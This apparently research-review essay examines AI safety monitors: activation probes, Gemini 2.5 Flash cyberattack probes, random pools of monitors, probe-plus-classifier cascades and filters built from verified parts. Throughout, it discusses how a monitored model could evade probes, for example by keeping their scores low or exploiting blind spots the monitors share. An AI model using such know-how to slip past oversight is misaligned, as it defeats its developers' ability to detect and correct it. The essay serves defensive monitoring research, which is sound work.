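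Developers also have to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training because, according to *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, optimization can reshape a model's activations so that they evade probes. This means giving up a possible source of guidance for training, which Alfano and colleagues want to investigate. They leave open whether their probe would withstand a model that tries to evade it, particularly if the probe's scores are used in training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests a similar use of verdicts, with classifier signals influencing the model's choice of words as it writes.

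A monitor's verdicts can affect training even if no training step uses them. Suppose a developer discards every model that the monitor flags and trains another. If every version is dangerous and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one does, the developer would deploy a model selected for evading the monitor, although no model was given a score. The developer could avoid this by using a separate monitor for the final check, one that plays no part in choosing between versions.

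### A monitor fitted to a frozen model

The contradicting programs, c and u, both fail if the developer freezes the model's weights before training the probe and keeps the probe out of the model's input.

Refitting a probe takes little data, so a developer could replace one often. In an online summary of their probe research, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that their original probe ranked a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one 91% of the time. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised this to 94%, and 256 examples raised it above 97%, better than any of the language models they tested.

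However, a new probe may make the same mistakes as the old one. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs with 100 random seeds. Choosing the seed that did best on validation data, instead of a typical one, lowered the weighted test error by only 0.008 on average, while changing the design lowered it by up to 0.039. These averages don't show whether the probes missed the same prompts, but they suggest that retraining the same design changes a probe less than switching to a new design. A model that knows how the probe is designed and trained might also anticipate what a retrained one will detect, and models fine-tuned to evade probes have evaded new ones too.

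The developer also needs labelled examples of the behaviour the probe should detect. Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 97.8% of harmful conversations in the company's synthetic data and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones. On data from real use, it caught 92.5% and flagged 6.9%. If a model has never shown a particular misbehaviour, the developer may have no real examples of it and have to rely on synthetic ones.

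The model also has to stay frozen. A developer who updates the model needs to check the probe again and usually refit it, and a model that keeps learning while in use is never frozen.

### Google DeepMind's production probes

Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed public account of probes built for a commercial model. They built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected reads one layer near the middle of the model. It processes each token's activation with a small neural network, then uses ten sets of learned weights to average the results over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens. The highest-scoring stretch determines the verdict.

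The researchers compared it with a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read the prompts as text.

| Test | Selected probe | Simple linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
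| Misses on short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses on very long attacks | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Misses on attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses on known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Misses on attacks that another model disguised | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. Across all the tests, the selected probe did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

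Very long prompts were the main engineering problem. The test prompts contained up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless software code, with a short harmful request somewhere among them. Averaging over so many tokens hides the request. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 score 0, the average is about 0.001. Using only the highest-scoring tokens can cause false alarms, because some of a million harmless tokens may score high by chance. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of long ordinary prompts. Averaging over short stretches reduced both kinds of error. An ordinary attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, also worked when trained directly on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

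The results against adversarial inputs were much weaker. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence, and cite research arguing that such a reduction may be impossible. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed a fifth of the disguised attacks, so the difficulty isn't limited to probes.

These probes read only the user's prompt, so they can catch a person asking for help with an attack but can't detect a model that begins to misbehave while answering a harmless request. Google DeepMind's experience with them is therefore evidence about malicious users, not about models that try to defeat their own monitor.

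### A secret draw from a pool

A developer could build ten monitors and secretly pick two at random for each check. A model with copies of all ten could compute every monitor's output, but not which two the developer had picked.

Suppose a dangerous state escapes seven of the ten. The first monitor drawn misses it with probability 7/10, and the second then misses it with probability 6/9. The chance that at least one catches it is

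1 − (7/10 × 6/9) = 1 − 42/90 ≈ 53%.

| Monitors drawn | Chance that at least one catches the state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 8 or more | 100% |

Running all ten monitors would catch this state every time, and probes use little enough compute to make that practical. The reason to draw only two is to limit false alarms. If each monitor flags a different 1% of harmless cases, running all ten flags 10% of them and running two flags 2%.

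How often the developer should draw new monitors depends on the threat. Suppose a model has to commit five bad acts without setting off any alarm, and each act produces the same state. If the developer draws two new monitors for each act, the model's chance of escaping all five checks is (42/90)⁵, or about 2%. If the developer keeps the first pair, the chance is 47%. But a malicious user who can open new accounts may need only one success in five attempts. New draws give that user a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 47% for a fixed pair.

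A fixed pair's verdicts gradually reveal which monitors are in use. Algorithms that track statistics over a stream of data face a similar problem when an adversary chooses the data after seeing earlier results. *L_p Sampling in Distributed Data Streams with Applications to Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a solution called sketch switching. The algorithm keeps several copies of itself, each with independent random choices, and reveals nothing from a copy until it needs that copy's result. It then repeats this result until the true value has grown by a set factor, and switches to a fresh copy. The adversary therefore learns about a copy's random choices only after the algorithm no longer needs them. A developer could similarly retire a monitor after it raises a visible alarm, but would need a large supply of monitors that make different mistakes.

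If all ten monitors share the same blind spot, drawing them at random adds nothing. The calculation becomes 1 − (10/10 × 9/9) = 0, and it stays at 0 however many monitors the developer draws. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves more generally that if good and bad runs produce the same observations with the same probabilities, and the monitor's random choices relate to those observations in the same way in both, then any alarm rule goes off equally often in both. The monitor's catch rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate. A second monitor that only rereads the same record has the same limit, which is the randomized version of Mahran's result about adding monitors.

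Monitors with different designs can still miss the same attacks. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple linear probe missed 99% of very long attacks, and an ordinary attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88%. A monitor drawn from a pool of only these two would rarely catch such an attack. A developer therefore has to test which cases each monitor misses and choose the pool accordingly.

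### A cheap probe backed by a classifier

Another way to combine monitors is to have a probe check everything and send some cases to a language model for review. To contradict the combined verdict in those cases, the monitored model would also have to compute the language model's answer. That takes far more computation than a probe's score, and a copy of the language model would be much harder to fit inside the monitored model than a copy of the probe.

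McKenzie and colleagues tested this arrangement on high-stakes conversations, where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical advice. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them mostly on real text, including medical records and harmful requests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

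In the combined system, the probe scored every conversation. A language model also scored the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores. For a given amount of compute, this ranked cases better than either method alone with every language model except the one that used the most compute, Llama-3.3-70B. With that model, the combination did about as well as the model alone while using a fraction of the compute. When a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights scored only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination did as well as that model did alone on all cases. Adding a model with 1 billion weights improved the result even though that model was worse than the probe. The researchers take this as a sign that probes and language models make different kinds of mistakes.

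The rule of choosing scores near the median wouldn't carry over directly to ordinary traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the uncertain cases lay near the middle of the ranking. If only one conversation in a thousand is dangerous, the middle of the ranking consists of ordinary conversations, and the language model would review those instead of the uncertain ones.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by using two thresholds for the probe's score. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the higher threshold triggers an alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Another version cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash and still had a lower overall error.

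Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has a single escalation threshold. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a language-model classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe added evidence that a second classifier wouldn't have.

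In all three systems, a dangerous case that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the second-stage language model. A monitored model that can keep the probe's score low enough needs no knowledge of the second stage, so the design removes no premise of the argument in these cases. McKenzie and colleagues warn that relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions is risky.

A developer could reduce this weakness by also sending the language-model classifier a secret random sample of low-scoring cases. In Anthropic's system, a 2% sample would raise the share of traffic the classifier reads from 5.5% to about 7.4%. The sample would catch at most one in fifty of the harmful cases that the probe scores low, which is too few to prevent most of the harm but perhaps enough to reveal that the probe has a blind spot.

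### Systems built from verified parts

Melo and colleagues accept that no program can determine for every AI system whether it meets a given standard. They propose building systems only from parts that provably meet the standard, joined by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way meets the standard, and there are infinitely many such systems.

A simple example is a filter. A judge, a program that represents the standard, accepts or rejects the model's output for a given input. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a default output that the judge is certain to accept. Even a model that knows everything about the judge can't get a rejected output released, so it loses the freedom to act on what it knows. Runtime monitors block actions in much the same way.

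This works only if the model always finishes, because the judge needs an output to examine. A single pass through a neural network always ends, but an agent runs a model in a loop and may continue indefinitely. Melo and colleagues therefore require every system to stop after a limited number of steps. One method is a counter that forces the system into a final state it can't leave. Another is a reward that falls over time, until reaching any goal would no longer make up for the reward lost by continuing. The falling reward works only if the system pursues the reward it was given, which is part of what the developer wanted to prove. A counter outside the model doesn't depend on the model's goals.

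A limit on steps also makes an exhaustive check possible in principle. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of possibilities to something like 2⁸⁰ instead of 2^1,000,000, but checking 2⁸⁰ possibilities at a trillion per second would still take about 38,000 years. The filter avoids this search by checking each output only when the model produces it.

The filter has its own drawbacks. The judge has to examine every output, and default answers make the system less useful. An attacker may also be able to trigger the default on purpose. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes the same weakness in network control, where an attacker can force the system at will into a safe fallback that prevents the dangerous outcome but interrupts the service.

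The largest gap is the judge, the program that decides which outputs are acceptable. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a correct one, and they call this the main practical difficulty. If a developer uses a trained classifier as the judge, the proof guarantees only that the classifier accepts every output. An accepted output could still be harmful, just as a harmful output can score below a probe's threshold. They also stress that a system whose alignment is decidable isn't necessarily aligned. Someone could use the same construction to build a provably misaligned system.

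Some properties are also much easier to preserve than others when parts are combined. If two parts each finish in a limited time, running one after the other does too. But two harmless steps can be harmful together, as Schneider's example of reading a file and then sending a message shows. A developer would need a proof that covers such combinations, and Melo and colleagues leave applying their method to language models for future work.
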